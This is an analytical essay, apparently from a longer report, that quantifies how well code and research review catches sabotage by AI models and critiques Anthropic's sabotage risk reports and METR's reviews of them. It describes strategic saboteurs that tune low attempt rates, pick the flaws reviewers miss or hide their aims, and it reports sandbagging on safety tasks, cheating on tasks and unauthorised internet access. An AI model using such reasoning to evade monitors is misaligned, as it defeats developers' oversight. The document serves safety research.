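A check that is good enough for 2,000 proposals may be far too weak for a year's work. The earlier estimate for 100 developers was 48,000 changes a year, and at that volume a check that catches 98% of harmful changes has a 62% chance of accepting at least one. Reducing that chance to 1% would require catching 99.98% of harmful changes, compared with 99.5% for 2,000 proposals. Reviewers in the experiments on code review and research audits fell far short of both rates.

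The formula assumes that every proposal carries the same small risk, but the risk may be concentrated in a few model versions. Suppose nine versions in ten never sabotage anything and the tenth sabotages 1% of its changes. The average base rate is still one in 1,000. With a catch rate of 80%, the chance of accepting at least one harmful change among 2,000 is now about 10% instead of 33%, because most versions have no harmful changes to accept. But a developer using the bad version would accept four harmful changes on average, so it matters a great deal how soon the developer notices and stops using it.

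### Stopping at the first catch

Suppose the developer suspends the model as soon as a check catches one harmful change, and that the model keeps making attempts until then. At least k harmful changes get in first only if the check misses the first k attempts, which has probability (1 − d)^k. Adding these probabilities for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on gives the average number of harmful changes accepted before the first catch:

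(1 − d) + (1 − d)^2 + (1 − d)^3 + … = (1 − d) / d.

If a model is stopped the first time it is caught, the number of harmful changes accepted before then is on average 1 at a catch rate of 50%, 0.25 at 80% and 0.02 at 98%. The base rate of attempts doesn't affect these numbers, because rarer attempts delay the first catch without changing how many get through before it. Without the stopping rule, a model that made 48 attempts in a year would on average get 24 harmful changes accepted at 50%, about 10 at 80% and about 1 at 98%.

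The rule works only if the developer recognises the caught change as sabotage. A reviewer who mistakes it for an ordinary bug will reject it and let the loop continue. If reviewers recognise a share s of the harmful changes they catch, the average number they accept before the loop stops becomes (1 − d) / (d × s). At a catch rate d of 80%, reviewers who recognise one in ten accept an average of 2.5 harmful changes, ten times as many as with perfect recognition. Since the same flaw can be an error, a reward hack or sabotage, s may well be low.

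Stopping at the first catch also leaves earlier harmful changes in place. At a catch rate of 50%, on average one will already be in the codebase by then. The catch is therefore a reason to review the model's accepted work again, as the Linux developers did with the University of Minnesota's.

### What a clean record proves

A developer who has never caught a model sabotaging anything may want to know how low the base rate must be. Suppose the developer audits m randomly chosen changes and finds nothing. Each audit finds sabotage with probability q × d, so the chance of a clean record is (1 − qd)^m. This falls below 5% once q exceeds roughly

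3 / (m × d).

The developer can therefore be 95% confident that the base rate is below this figure. The figure comes from the 3/n rule in the section on tests, adjusted for auditors who miss things.

With 300 clean audits and a perfect auditor, the upper bound on the base rate of sabotage is 1%. If the auditor catches only half of all sabotage, the bound is 2%, so as many as 960 of 48,000 changes could be harmful. The same auditor would need 6,000 clean audits to show that the base rate is below one in 1,000.

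For research, the bound is looser still. In the November 2026 study by Shenoy and colleagues, 17 of the 55 human audits of sabotaged records (31%) fully identified at least one major flaw. If that counts as a catch, 300 clean audits would show only that the base rate is below about 3%, and would take 450 hours at 90 minutes each.

Many developers will audit changes that have already passed review. The bound then applies to accepted changes, and d has to be the catch rate for flaws the first reviewer missed. This rate is probably lower than the catch rate for flaws in general, because the first reviewer has already caught the easy ones.

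Random audits are also a poor way to find a single backdoor. If one of 48,000 changes contains it, a sample of 300 has a 0.6% chance of including that change, and the auditor could still miss the backdoor.

### How many alarms are real

When a check flags a change, the chance that the change is harmful follows from Bayes' rule. With f as the false-alarm rate,

P(harmful, given a flag) = qd / (qd + (1 − q)f).

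Shenoy and colleagues calculated how often their human auditors' flags would be correct if sabotage were rare. At a threshold of 50%, the auditors caught 55% of sabotaged projects and wrongly flagged 35% of honest ones. If 1% of projects were sabotaged and these rates stayed the same, 10,000 audits would produce about 55 correct flags and 3,435 false ones, so only about 1.6% of flagged projects would be sabotaged.

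Auditors who expected sabotage to be rare would probably raise fewer flags of both kinds, so this is an illustration, not a forecast. But the developer would learn little from a flag by these auditors, since it raises the probability of sabotage from 1% to only 1.6%.

A stricter threshold does not clearly help. At 70%, the same calculation gives about 1.1%. At 90%, the auditors flagged two sabotaged records and no honest ones. By the 3/n rule, no false alarms in 49 audits of honest records is consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to about 6%. At that rate, fewer than 1% of flags would be correct.

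For half of all flags to be right, the catch rate must be (1 − q) / q times the false-alarm rate, where q is the base rate. At a base rate of 1%, that ratio is 99, so a check with a catch rate of 80% would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.8%. The human auditors' catch rate was 1.6 times their false-alarm rate.

A check can be useful even when most of its flags are wrong, as long as investigating each flag takes little effort. A second check can reduce that effort by sorting through the flags before people see them. In April, Anthropic described a system of this kind for monitoring internal use of its models. One of its monitors flagged about 1% of the traffic it read, and a second stage discarded 95% of those flags, leaving about one item in 2,000. A summarising tool then picked around 30 a week for a researcher to look at.

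Each stage can also discard real problems. When Anthropic mixed five transcripts of staged misconduct into a day's traffic, the second stage forwarded four of them. Five transcripts are too few to estimate that stage's catch rate, but the overall catch rate cannot be higher than that of the weakest stage.

### What a second reviewer adds

If two reviewers each catch 80% of harmful changes and miss them independently, both miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. If they miss exactly the same changes, the second adds nothing. In between, with ρ as the correlation between their misses,

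P(both miss) = (1 − d)^2 + ρ × d(1 − d).

The last column below returns to the model that sabotages one in 1,000 of its 2,000 changes.

| Correlation between misses | Combined catch rate | Chance of accepting at least one harmful change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 21% |
| 1 | 80% | 33% |

Moderate overlap removes half the gain in the catch rate. Adding reviewers will not fix this if they all miss some of the same flaws. Suppose every reviewer misses the same 10% of flaws and catches most of the rest. The combined catch rate then rises towards 90% as reviewers join but never exceeds it.

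The research audits allow a rough comparison of different pairs. The table shows how much of the major sabotage each pair identified, with half credit for partial identifications. The last column shows what the pair would have scored if its members had missed flaws independently and all flaws had been equally hard to find.

| Pair of auditors | Separate scores | Pooled score | Score if independent |
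|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 25% each | 38% | 44% |
| A person and Claude Fable 5.1 | 25% and 44% | 52% | 58% |
| Two audits by Claude Fable 5.1 | 44% each | 56% | 69% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol | 44% each | 57% | 69% |

Pairing the two models was hardly better than using one of them twice, even though they come from different companies. A human reviewer overlapped less with Fable 5.1 than a second model audit did, but people found so little on their own that adding the second model audit still helped more. The last three pairs differ only slightly, and the comparison uses only 12 sabotaged records, so another set of projects could reverse their order.

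For five of the 17 major flaws, no auditor found even part of the problem. Therefore, no combination of the study's audits could have scored above 71% on major flaws, even if a developer had picked out every correct guess.

A second reviewer also raises or lowers the number of false alarms, depending on how the developer combines the two opinions. The next table assumes two independent reviewers, each with a catch rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, and a base rate of 1%.

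| Rule | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 80% | 10% | 7% |
| Flag if either reviewer objects | 96% | 19% | 5% |
| Flag only if both object | 64% | 1% | 39% |

Where a missed change would do serious harm, the developer should act if either reviewer objects, and accept the extra work. Requiring both to object makes more sense for drastic responses, such as suspending a model that many teams depend on.

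### Whether a saboteur would try again

Each sabotage attempt gives the developer another chance to notice. Anthropic relied on this in its April risk assessment, arguing that a model that attempts sabotage at all would probably do so more than once. Much of the company's monitoring happens after the model has acted, so it offers little protection against a single successful attempt but could stop a series of attempts.

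The calculation behind the argument supposes that a model has n good opportunities and takes each one independently with probability p. A model that wanted to act exactly once would do best to choose p = 1/n. Its chance of success would then be

P(exactly one attempt) = n × (1/n) × (1 − 1/n)^(n−1) = (1 − 1/n)^(n−1),

and therefore

P(no attempts, or at least two) = 1 − (1 − 1/n)^(n−1).

With three opportunities this is 56%, and as n grows it tends to 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. (The footnote in Anthropic's report omits the leading "1 −", so the formula as printed tends to 37%. The percentages beside it match the correct version.)

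Anthropic concludes that even a model that had tuned its rate perfectly would more likely than not fail to act exactly once. That is correct, but the 63% includes the case in which the model never acts. For large n, the chance of no attempts is about 37% and the chance of at least two is about 26%. Given that the model makes a first attempt, the chance that it makes another is

26% / 63% ≈ 42%.

At this rate, a model that attempts sabotage would make only one attempt 58% of the time, so the calculation alone does not support the claim that a model that tries once will probably try again.

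Whether it will depends on how many attempts it makes on average, λ = np. When opportunities are numerous and each attempt is unlikely,

P(at least two attempts, given at least one) = 1 − λ / (e^λ − 1).

The last column of the table adds a check that catches 80% of attempts.

| Average number of attempts (λ) | Chance of any attempt | Chance of a repeat, given one | Chance of never being caught, given an attempt |
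|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 5% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 39% | 23% | 16% |
| 1 | 63% | 42% | 13% |
| 2 | 86% | 69% | 8% |
| 5 | 99% | 97% | 1% |

After a first attempt, a repeat is more likely than not if the average exceeds about 1.26 attempts. Anthropic adds that a real model is unlikely to tune its rate perfectly, which makes "never, or at least twice" even more probable. But a rate that is too low mostly raises the chance of "never". At an average of 0.5 attempts, the chance of "never, or at least twice" rises to 70%, while the chance of a repeat after a first attempt falls to 23%.

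A better argument for Anthropic's conclusion is that the developer doesn't know how often a misbehaving model would make an attempt. Suppose half of the models that might misbehave would average 0.1 attempts and the other half 5. Nearly all the models that make an attempt would come from the second half, so the chance of a repeat after a first attempt would be 89%. A long period of use also makes a repeat more likely. A model that makes an attempt in one of every 10,000 changes would average about five attempts over 48,000 changes, although its second attempt would come about two and a half months after the first.

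The assumption that attempts are independent is reasonable for a model whose sessions share no memory, because one session has no information about what happened in another. The assumption is weaker for a model that misbehaves only under a narrow condition, because it will act only as often as the condition occurs, which may be once. Anthropic makes an exception for cases in which the first attempt changes the model's weights or instructions to discourage later attempts.

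Anthropic also tested whether its models could perform a harmless action at a chosen low rate. Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 could do this with help, and Mythos Preview was worse at it. In more realistic settings, all three ended up never performing the action. This is some evidence that the models could not sabotage work at a carefully chosen low rate, though Anthropic could not entirely rule out that Mythos Preview had underperformed on purpose.

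The repeated-attempt argument was part of the April case for rating the overall risk "very low". Anthropic later raised the rating to "low". In its September system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it attributed the change to uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. Those incidents do not directly affect this calculation.

### Why average catch rates mislead

All the formulas so far treat d as fixed, although a strategic proposer can choose the flaws that reviewers are worst at finding.

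Suppose a reviewer catches 98% of nine kinds of flaw but only 20% of a tenth. If all ten kinds are equally common, the average catch rate is 90%, and the model expected to make two attempts has an 18% chance of getting a harmful change accepted. If it always uses the tenth kind, its chance is 80%. Training the reviewer better on the other nine kinds would raise the average without reducing this risk.

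Review is also less effective against a model that can predict which of its harmful changes would be caught. If a model makes 48 attempts a year and the check catches 80% of them, about 10 harmful changes get through and 38 are caught. A model that can tell which attempts would be caught can do honest work in those cases instead. The same 10 harmful changes get through, but the developer catches nothing, so the rule to stop at the first catch never takes effect. That rule would have limited a model without this ability to an average of 0.25 harmful changes.

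It seems possible for a proposer to predict partly how likely an attack is to be caught, though perfect prediction is unrealistic. In the study by Shenoy and colleagues, the saboteur's ratings of how easy each attack would be to catch correlated moderately with how much the human auditors found (r = 0.53). Three of nine AI models predicted the human auditors' results better than the saboteur did. With only 11 rated attacks, these correlations are very uncertain. The saboteur also rated each attack after finishing it, whereas a proposer deciding whether to attempt one would have less information.

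Anthropic found mixed evidence on how well Mythos Preview chooses when to attempt hidden side tasks. It told the model to attempt them only when confident of escaping notice. In one set of tests, the model attempted a single task and succeeded about 35% of the time, clearly better than without the instruction. In another, the instruction lowered its success rate. Anthropic took this as some evidence that the model could not reliably recognise good opportunities, but noted that the tests did not closely match the sabotage it was worried about.

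A developer who expects a strategic proposer should compare the expected damage from an attempt on each part of the codebase, which is the chance that reviewers miss a flaw multiplied by the damage it would do. Suppose a flaw would do 100 units of damage in the login code and 1 unit in the code that formats reports, and reviewers catch 80% of flaws in both. An attempt on the login code then does 20 units of damage on average, and an attempt on the report code does 0.2. Even if nobody reviewed the report code, an attempt there would do only 1 unit. Reviewers would have to catch 99% of flaws in the login code to reduce its expected damage to 1 unit, so nearly all the extra effort should go there.

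The report code should still get occasional random audits, since the estimate of its importance may be wrong. Code can also become more important after its review, as in the earlier example of a script connected to a public website.

### One decisive change or many small ones

Suppose a plan for diffuse sabotage needs 100 separate acts, and reviewers have only a 5% chance of recognising each one. The chance that all 100 escape is 0.95^100, or 0.6%. If the developer stops the model at the first recognised act, even this weak check would nearly always end the plan early. A single decisive change would escape the same check 95% of the time, and reviewers would have to catch 99% of such changes to reduce that rate to 1%.

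The comparison depends on reviewers recognising small acts as deliberate, and they often can't. If the probability were 0.1% for each act instead of 5%, all 100 would escape 90% of the time. The developer then has to compare the model's average performance on ordinary tasks and on suspect ones, which it might want to undermine. If the model succeeds at a share p1 of ordinary tasks and p2 of the suspect ones, the number of tasks needed in each group is roughly

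7.8 × (p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)) / (p1 − p2)^2.

This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with the usual 5% risk of seeing one that isn't there. For a model that succeeds at 90% of ordinary tasks:

| Success rate on suspect tasks | Tasks needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 80% | about 200 |
| 85% | about 700 |
| 88% | about 3,800 |

Large losses of quality are therefore fairly easy to measure, but measuring small ones takes thousands of tasks. Shenoy and colleagues summarise a comparison of this kind by OpenAI, in which GPT-6 Astra completed fewer coding tasks framed as safety research than otherwise matched tasks without that framing. Much of the gap remained after OpenAI excluded refusals and cases where the model had stated an intention to withhold help.

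Averages over many changes can't reveal a single decisive one, so the developer has to catch it before accepting it or make sure that it can't do irreparable damage.

### Setting review by stakes and reversibility

For ordinary changes, a developer can decide on further review by comparing costs. One more review of a change is worthwhile if

c + f × a < q × Δd × L.

Here c is the cost of the review, a is the cost of investigating an alarm, and Δd is the increase in the catch rate. L is the harm that would remain even if the developer eventually found and reverted the change.

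Suppose a second review costs $100 and raises false alarms on 10% of changes, and each false alarm costs $500 to investigate. The left side is then $150. If the base rate is one in 1,000 and the second review raises the catch rate from 80% to 88%, the review is worthwhile for any change whose failure would cost more than about $1.9 million. If the reviewers' misses were independent, the catch rate would rise to 96% and the threshold would fall to about $940,000.

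How reversible a change is affects L. A billing flaw that costs $10,000 a day and takes 30 days to find does $300,000 of damage, which is too little to justify the second review. If the flaw would take a year to find, the damage is $3.65 million and the review is worthwhile. Faster discovery can therefore replace some review before acceptance, though not for a leak that does its damage within seconds.

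The least certain number in the calculation is q, the base rate of sabotage. If the only evidence is 300 clean audits by an auditor who catches half of all sabotage, the base rate could be as high as 2%, and the threshold for the second review would fall from $1.9 million to about $94,000. A developer who wants to review less has to gather better evidence about the model first.

For a change that could do catastrophic and irreversible harm, the developer should not multiply by q at all. Estimates of q come from tests and past conduct, both of which a strategic proposer may have got through cleanly, and nobody can learn from the first failure in time to prevent it. The safer course is to assume an attempt, as AI control does, and ask whether (1 − d) × L is tolerable, with d as the catch rate for the hardest kind of flaw. These considerations lead to the following rule:

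| | Harm a revert can undo | Harm a revert cannot undo |
|---|---|---|
| Low stakes | Automatic tests, with random audits after acceptance | Automatic tests and one careful review before acceptance |
| High stakes | Review before acceptance, gradual release, and records that make the change easy to trace and remove | Assume an attempt: require reviewers with different weaknesses and let any one of them block the change, and prove the critical properties where possible |

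Anthropic likewise calls monitoring after the fact unsuitable for actions that cannot be reversed. In the bottom right cell, though, several reviewers may not be enough. Suppose a change could expose a model's weights, and each reviewer catches only half of the hardest flaws. If their misses were independent, two reviewers would still let through one attempt in four, and it would take seven to get below 1%. Real reviewers' misses overlap, so even seven would probably not be enough. The developer would do better to reduce L, for example by running the code where it can't reach the weights, or to have people write that part of the system.

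## How AI developers justify trusting reviewed changes

AI developers already build on large amounts of code that their models wrote, so they need reasons to think this is safe enough. Anthropic has published the fullest argument, in a series of risk reports that began in October 2025.

The reports assess how likely a model's misaligned actions are to contribute to a catastrophe, not how many of Claude's changes contain sabotage. Anthropic is most concerned with cases that could raise the chance of a global catastrophe by half or more. The risk can therefore be rated "very low" even if the codebase contains some harmful changes.

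### Three routes from a proposed change to serious harm

In April 2026 Anthropic described six ways Mythos Preview could help bring about later harm. Three of them involve changes to code or research, and a fourth involves training data. For each, the company listed the factors that make harm unlikely and rated every factor weak or moderate.

| Route | What the model would have to do | Moderate factors | Weak factors |
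|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuse underperformance on safety research | A very large number of simple acts | The model probably lacks the propensity; staff don't rely on its work unchecked | Monitoring; training that rewards good work |
| Targeted undermining of safety research | A few well-chosen acts, subtle enough to escape notice | Probable lack of propensity; monitoring | Staff don't rely on its work unchecked |
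| Code backdoors that help later models | Many attempts, careful strategy or both, with great skill at avoiding suspicion | Probable lack of propensity; monitoring; other security measures | None listed |
| Poisoned training data | Enough altered data to change a later model without prompting an investigation | Probable lack of propensity | Checks on the data; better safeguards in future |

Anthropic argues that the more damage diffuse underperformance does, the more likely it is to be discovered. Rare, minor underperformance could escape notice but would do little harm, while frequent, severe underperformance would probably be obvious to researchers who closely watch the quality of Claude's work. The difficult cases lie in between. By the earlier calculation, detecting a fall in success rate from 90% to 85% takes about 700 tasks of each kind, and a loss of that size could still slow a research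 programme.

Anthropic also relies on its staff's habit of checking Claude's work. It says no critical part of its research depends on Claude without human review or some other check. On any project that is somebody's main priority, it expects selective underperformance by Claude would be unlikely to reverse the overall conclusion, or to more than quadruple the time needed to build an experiment or safeguard. Within that limit, a safeguard that should take one month could still take four. Anthropic expects this protection to weaken as models become more reliable and people have less reason to check them.

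Honest errors make this kind of sabotage harder to recognise. The mistakes Anthropic's staff have learned to expect from Mythos Preview include simple ones that make a safety measure look less promising than it is, a result a saboteur might also want.

Training offers some protection too, because it rewards models for doing well on coding and machine learning tasks with checkable results. Anthropic thinks this protection partly carries over to safety research, where scores have improved much as they have on general tasks. It considers the protection weak, and notes that it does not currently train models directly to perform well on safety tasks.

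Targeted undermining requires far fewer acts. The most likely targets are the most important experiments among those where staff have some reason to trust the model's contribution. Anthropic argues that it could reverse most of the harm if it found the tampering reasonably quickly, and that catching even a small share of attempts would probably be enough, because staff would then search for the others. This argument assumes that the model makes several attempts, which the earlier calculation does not guarantee. Some damage could also occur before reviewers caught the first attempt. In the study by Shenoy and colleagues, people fully identified a major flaw in 31% of audits. If reviewers caught the same share of sabotage attempts, about two would succeed on average before one was caught.

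To be useful, a code backdoor must be easy for a later model to find but hard for Anthropic's staff, who can use models to search for flaws themselves. It must also add a lot to the vulnerabilities already in the code. A later model far more capable than any available to the staff could find such a backdoor, but it might be able to break in without one. Anthropic concludes that planting a useful backdoor would take considerable strategy or many attempts.

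The company also tested Mythos Preview in scenarios where it could tamper with important internal code, and saw no competent, consistently subtle misconduct. It thinks a vulnerability would more likely be a side effect of the model working around an obstacle than deliberate sabotage. Its other security measures include limits on traffic to the internet and between groups of machines. These could limit the harm from a backdoor that every reviewer had missed, and they don't depend on a judgement about the model's intentions.

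Of the four routes, poisoned training data has the weakest protection against it, with only one moderate mitigating factor. To give a later model a consistent hidden aim, Mythos Preview would have to alter more data than a single session could produce. Making the later model misbehave only under a narrow condition would take less altered data, but Mythos Preview would still have to get that data into training unnoticed.

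### Where review is strongest

Humans and a Claude model review Anthropic's pull requests, which also go through invariant tests where appropriate. Anthropic says it reviews security-related code much more consistently than early-stage research code, which reaches the main shared codebase less often. The review process is therefore better suited to finding backdoors than to finding sabotage of safety research.

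Catching sabotage in research depends more on somebody noticing that a result looks wrong. The audit experiments give little reason to expect that somebody would, although Anthropic's researchers know their own projects much better than the auditors in those experiments did.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, written about the earlier Opus 4.6, recommended that Anthropic red-team its pull-request review by having people deliberately try to get bad changes accepted. Such a test could measure how often review catches planted flaws, and a moderate rating would then rest on a measurement instead of a judgement. METR also recommended using several different language models for important reviews, with people checking the results. In April the reviewing model and the main proposing model both came from Anthropic, so they may have been prone to miss some of the same flaws.

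### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic has raised its rating as its models have become more capable:

| Report | Models assessed | Anthropic's rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Models in use in summer 2025 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Mainly Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
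| August 2026 | Current models, including the unreleased "Model 2" | Low |

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) described *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, the first in the series, as practice for possible future obligations under the company's safety policy. METR (2025) reviewed it and agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, was the first that the policy required.

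In April Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned release so far but still judged it riskier than earlier models, because it was more capable and worked more autonomously. Anthropic had also found errors in its own training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It did not think these errors were dangerous at that level of capability, but said the same standard of care would be insufficient for much stronger models.

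Anthropic attributed the August change to uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests and did not claim to have found a saboteur. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company was not slowing development broadly.

*Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, is the most detailed public commentary on the August report. Anthropic's main claims still supported a rating of "very low", but it separately rated the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, such as a backdoor planted through training data, as low. As thezvi points out, the overall risk can't be lower than the risk from any one source, so this claim alone would have required a rating of at least "low".

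The ratings are also not exactly comparable, because Anthropic changed what they cover. The February threat model included honest mistakes in high-stakes situations, while the April and August versions exclude honest mistakes. The April report also left out two routes through other AI developers and governments, because Mythos Preview was not generally available, and the August report includes them. If Anthropic had kept honest mistakes in scope, the later ratings would have been the same or higher.

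### How the August argument fits together

Anthropic divides the possible misalignment of its models into three kinds. Some is already known. Some might be unknown and *pervasive*, which means that it would appear across a broad range of situations. The rest might be unknown and context-dependent, appearing only under conditions too narrow to come up reliably in testing. For each kind, the company breaks the risk down as

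risk = P(it occurs) × harm if it occurs × share of that harm not prevented,

and the total is the sum of the three results.

| Kind of misalignment | Anthropic's view of the risk | Anthropic's view of its safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is low | Likely to prevent catastrophic harm |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely to prevent catastrophic harm |
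| Unknown and context-dependent | Expected harm is low, with less confidence | Likely to prevent catastrophic harm |

The formula shows where each estimate enters, but it cannot improve the estimates because, as thezvi notes, it is true by definition. If the model were pervasively misaligned and nobody knew, Anthropic would be relying on the same staff and tools that had already failed to notice, so thezvi doubts that the safeguards would be even somewhat likely to work. Nearly all the reassurance about pervasive misalignment therefore has to come from evidence that it does not exist.

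Another claim is that the eight routes in the August report are representative enough that a strong case against each also counts against similar risks. thezvi objects that a developer who prepares for eight known dangers has not shown that it can handle an unexpected one. Similarly, a program that passes the tests its author could see may still fail others.

### Whether models could hide their aims

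The August report's most important claim is that current models are unlikely to have strong *covert capabilities*, the ability to deliberately evade Anthropic's oversight. In the company's tests, the models were poor at reasoning without writing out their steps, keeping incriminating thoughts out of their written reasoning, disguising their actions and choosing when to act. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false.

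The reason is that much of the case consists of things nobody has seen. Let p be the probability, before any assessment, that a model is severely misaligned, and s the chance that the assessment would show signs of it if it were. If a well-aligned model never shows such signs, then

P(misaligned, given no signs) = p(1 − s) / (p(1 − s) + 1 − p).

Suppose p is 5%:

| Chance that the assessment would show signs (s) | Probability of misalignment after a clean assessment |
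|---|---|
| 95% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 2.6% |
| 10% | 4.5% |

The claim about covert capabilities is in effect a claim about s, the probability that an assessment detects misalignment when it is present. If models can't hide misalignment well, s is high and a clean assessment is strong evidence of good alignment. If they can, s is low and a clean assessment hardly changes the probability that the model is well aligned.

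Estimating s from tests of covert capabilities is difficult, because a model that is good at hiding might also hide that skill. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that neither capability tests nor auditing exercises provide strong evidence that an assessment would catch misalignment. In the auditing exercises described in previous sections, the saboteurs had often not been trained to hide.

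Redwood Research also points out that a model may need to be very good at hiding a misaligned aim for that aim to survive training, which would otherwise tend to remove it. Misaligned models would then be better at hiding than models in general. Suppose an assessment exposes 95% of misaligned models that hide badly and 10% of those that hide well. If one misaligned model in 20 hides well, the share of misaligned models the assessment exposes, s, is 91%. If training has removed most of the models that hide badly, and half of the remaining misaligned models hide well, s is 53%. With the same 5% starting probability, the chance of misalignment after a clean assessment is about 0.5% in the first case and 2.4% in the second.

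Anthropic's best reply is that models improve gradually, so earlier models would presumably have tried to hide a dangerous aim and been caught before any model could hide one reliably. The company has seen no such failures in models up to Opus 4.6. This argument is persuasive when each model is only slightly more capable than the last. Anthropic gave it less weight in April because the increase in capability from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview was larger than previous ones.

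The argument also assumes that someone would notice the failures. According to thezvi, models had unintended internet access 141,006 times in one of Anthropic's evaluations and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic discovered this only through a later review prompted by events at OpenAI. A model needs no skill at hiding if nobody is looking, so a test of covert capabilities would not reveal this weakness.

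If the covert-capabilities claim were wrong, evidence about the model's propensity and some of the monitoring would lose most of their value, leaving some routes more exposed than others. Anthropic would still have its staff's habit of checking the work to guard against diffuse underperformance, and its network restrictions to guard against backdoors. But the only remaining factor in the April report against targeted undermining of research would be the staff's limited trust in the model, a factor Anthropic rates as weak for that route.

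### What METR accepted and what it doubted

For its 2026 review of Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6, METR read the unredacted text, asked more than two dozen questions and judged each claim by how well Anthropic had explained the evidence, how good the reasoning was and whether METR agreed. It found the information sufficient for all the main claims about Opus 4.6 but had significant issues with much of the reasoning.

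| Anthropic's claim | METR's view of the reasoning | Did METR agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Its standard training is unlikely to produce dangerous, coherent misaligned goals | Significant issues | Mostly |
| Its assessment found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6 | Sufficient | Yes |
| Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| Limits on hidden reasoning and long-term planning make ambitious harm very difficult | Significant issues | Yes |

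METR could confirm that Anthropic had found no evidence of dangerous goals, but not that the assessment would have detected such goals if they existed. METR thought models could probably recognise many of the artificial test scenarios, and that Anthropic had not studied closely enough how this affected the models' behaviour.

METR also knew of misbehaviour that made it doubt how much the assessment could detect. In its own tests of how long a task each model could complete, METR found that Opus 4.6 cheated in 19 runs and Opus 4.5 in five. On another set of long programming tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of runs. METR warns that these comparisons between the two models are not rigorous, and cheating on a task is very different from pursuing a hidden plan. But an assessment that misses some bad behaviour may also miss more serious behaviour.

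METR's other major objection was that Anthropic had little evidence of what Opus 4.6 could not do. The main evidence was a survey of 16 employees, none of whom ultimately thought the model could be made to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Five had at first said this was likely or already possible, but changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. METR worried that the follow-up might have pressured them.

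Outside reviewers depend on the developer for information. For example, Anthropic told METR privately that its own test of hidden side tasks had methodological problems, and that Opus 4.6 was probably worse at such tasks than the published result suggested. This made METR slightly less worried about the model, but slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

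METR agreed with Anthropic about the targeted and backdoor routes, but only mostly agreed about diffuse underperformance and poisoned data, where the argument relied more on the alignment assessment. After Anthropic revised the report in March, METR dropped two significant issues and six minor ones, but its overall conclusion stayed the same.

Anthropic could have vetoed publication of METR's review. METR ended up rewording only one minor issue, to reveal less about the model's training, and says this did not affect its main conclusions. METR wants future reviews to allow redactions but not a general veto. Outside readers still have to take some of the exchange between METR and Anthropic on trust, because private information led METR to withdraw several objections.

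METR did not agree with all of Anthropic's "very low" risk ratings. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about the danger of AI speeding up research too fast.

METR's agreement about Opus 4.6 also does not carry over easily to newer models. METR said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents. Anthropic plans to use Model 2 only internally, so there will be no comparable public record for a model that may propose many of the company's own changes. The trust that oversees Anthropic can request an external review of the August report but had not done so, according to thezvi.

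### Safety cases before training

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Anthropic's reports are close to safety cases because they set out claims, supporting evidence and remaining doubts. In September 2026 OpenAI called for safety cases before frontier training continues.

The main difference is timing. Anthropic planned to publish its sabotage report on Opus 4.6 shortly after the model's launch, and its August report assesses models that were already in use. A case made before training has less evidence to draw on. Of the four claims METR reviewed, only the one about standard training practices could be made in advance, because the other three depend on tests of the finished model. Anthropic says its April findings do not automatically apply to similar later models, since small details of the final training can change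 how a model behaves. A developer could test partly trained versions, but would need to repeat the tests as training continued.

OpenAI and Google have published tests of how often their models misbehave. These results help estimate whether a model would attempt sabotage. A safety case also has to show that the checks would stop an attempt. To show this, the developer needs to know how often the checks catch deliberate flaws in the kinds of code and research it accepts.
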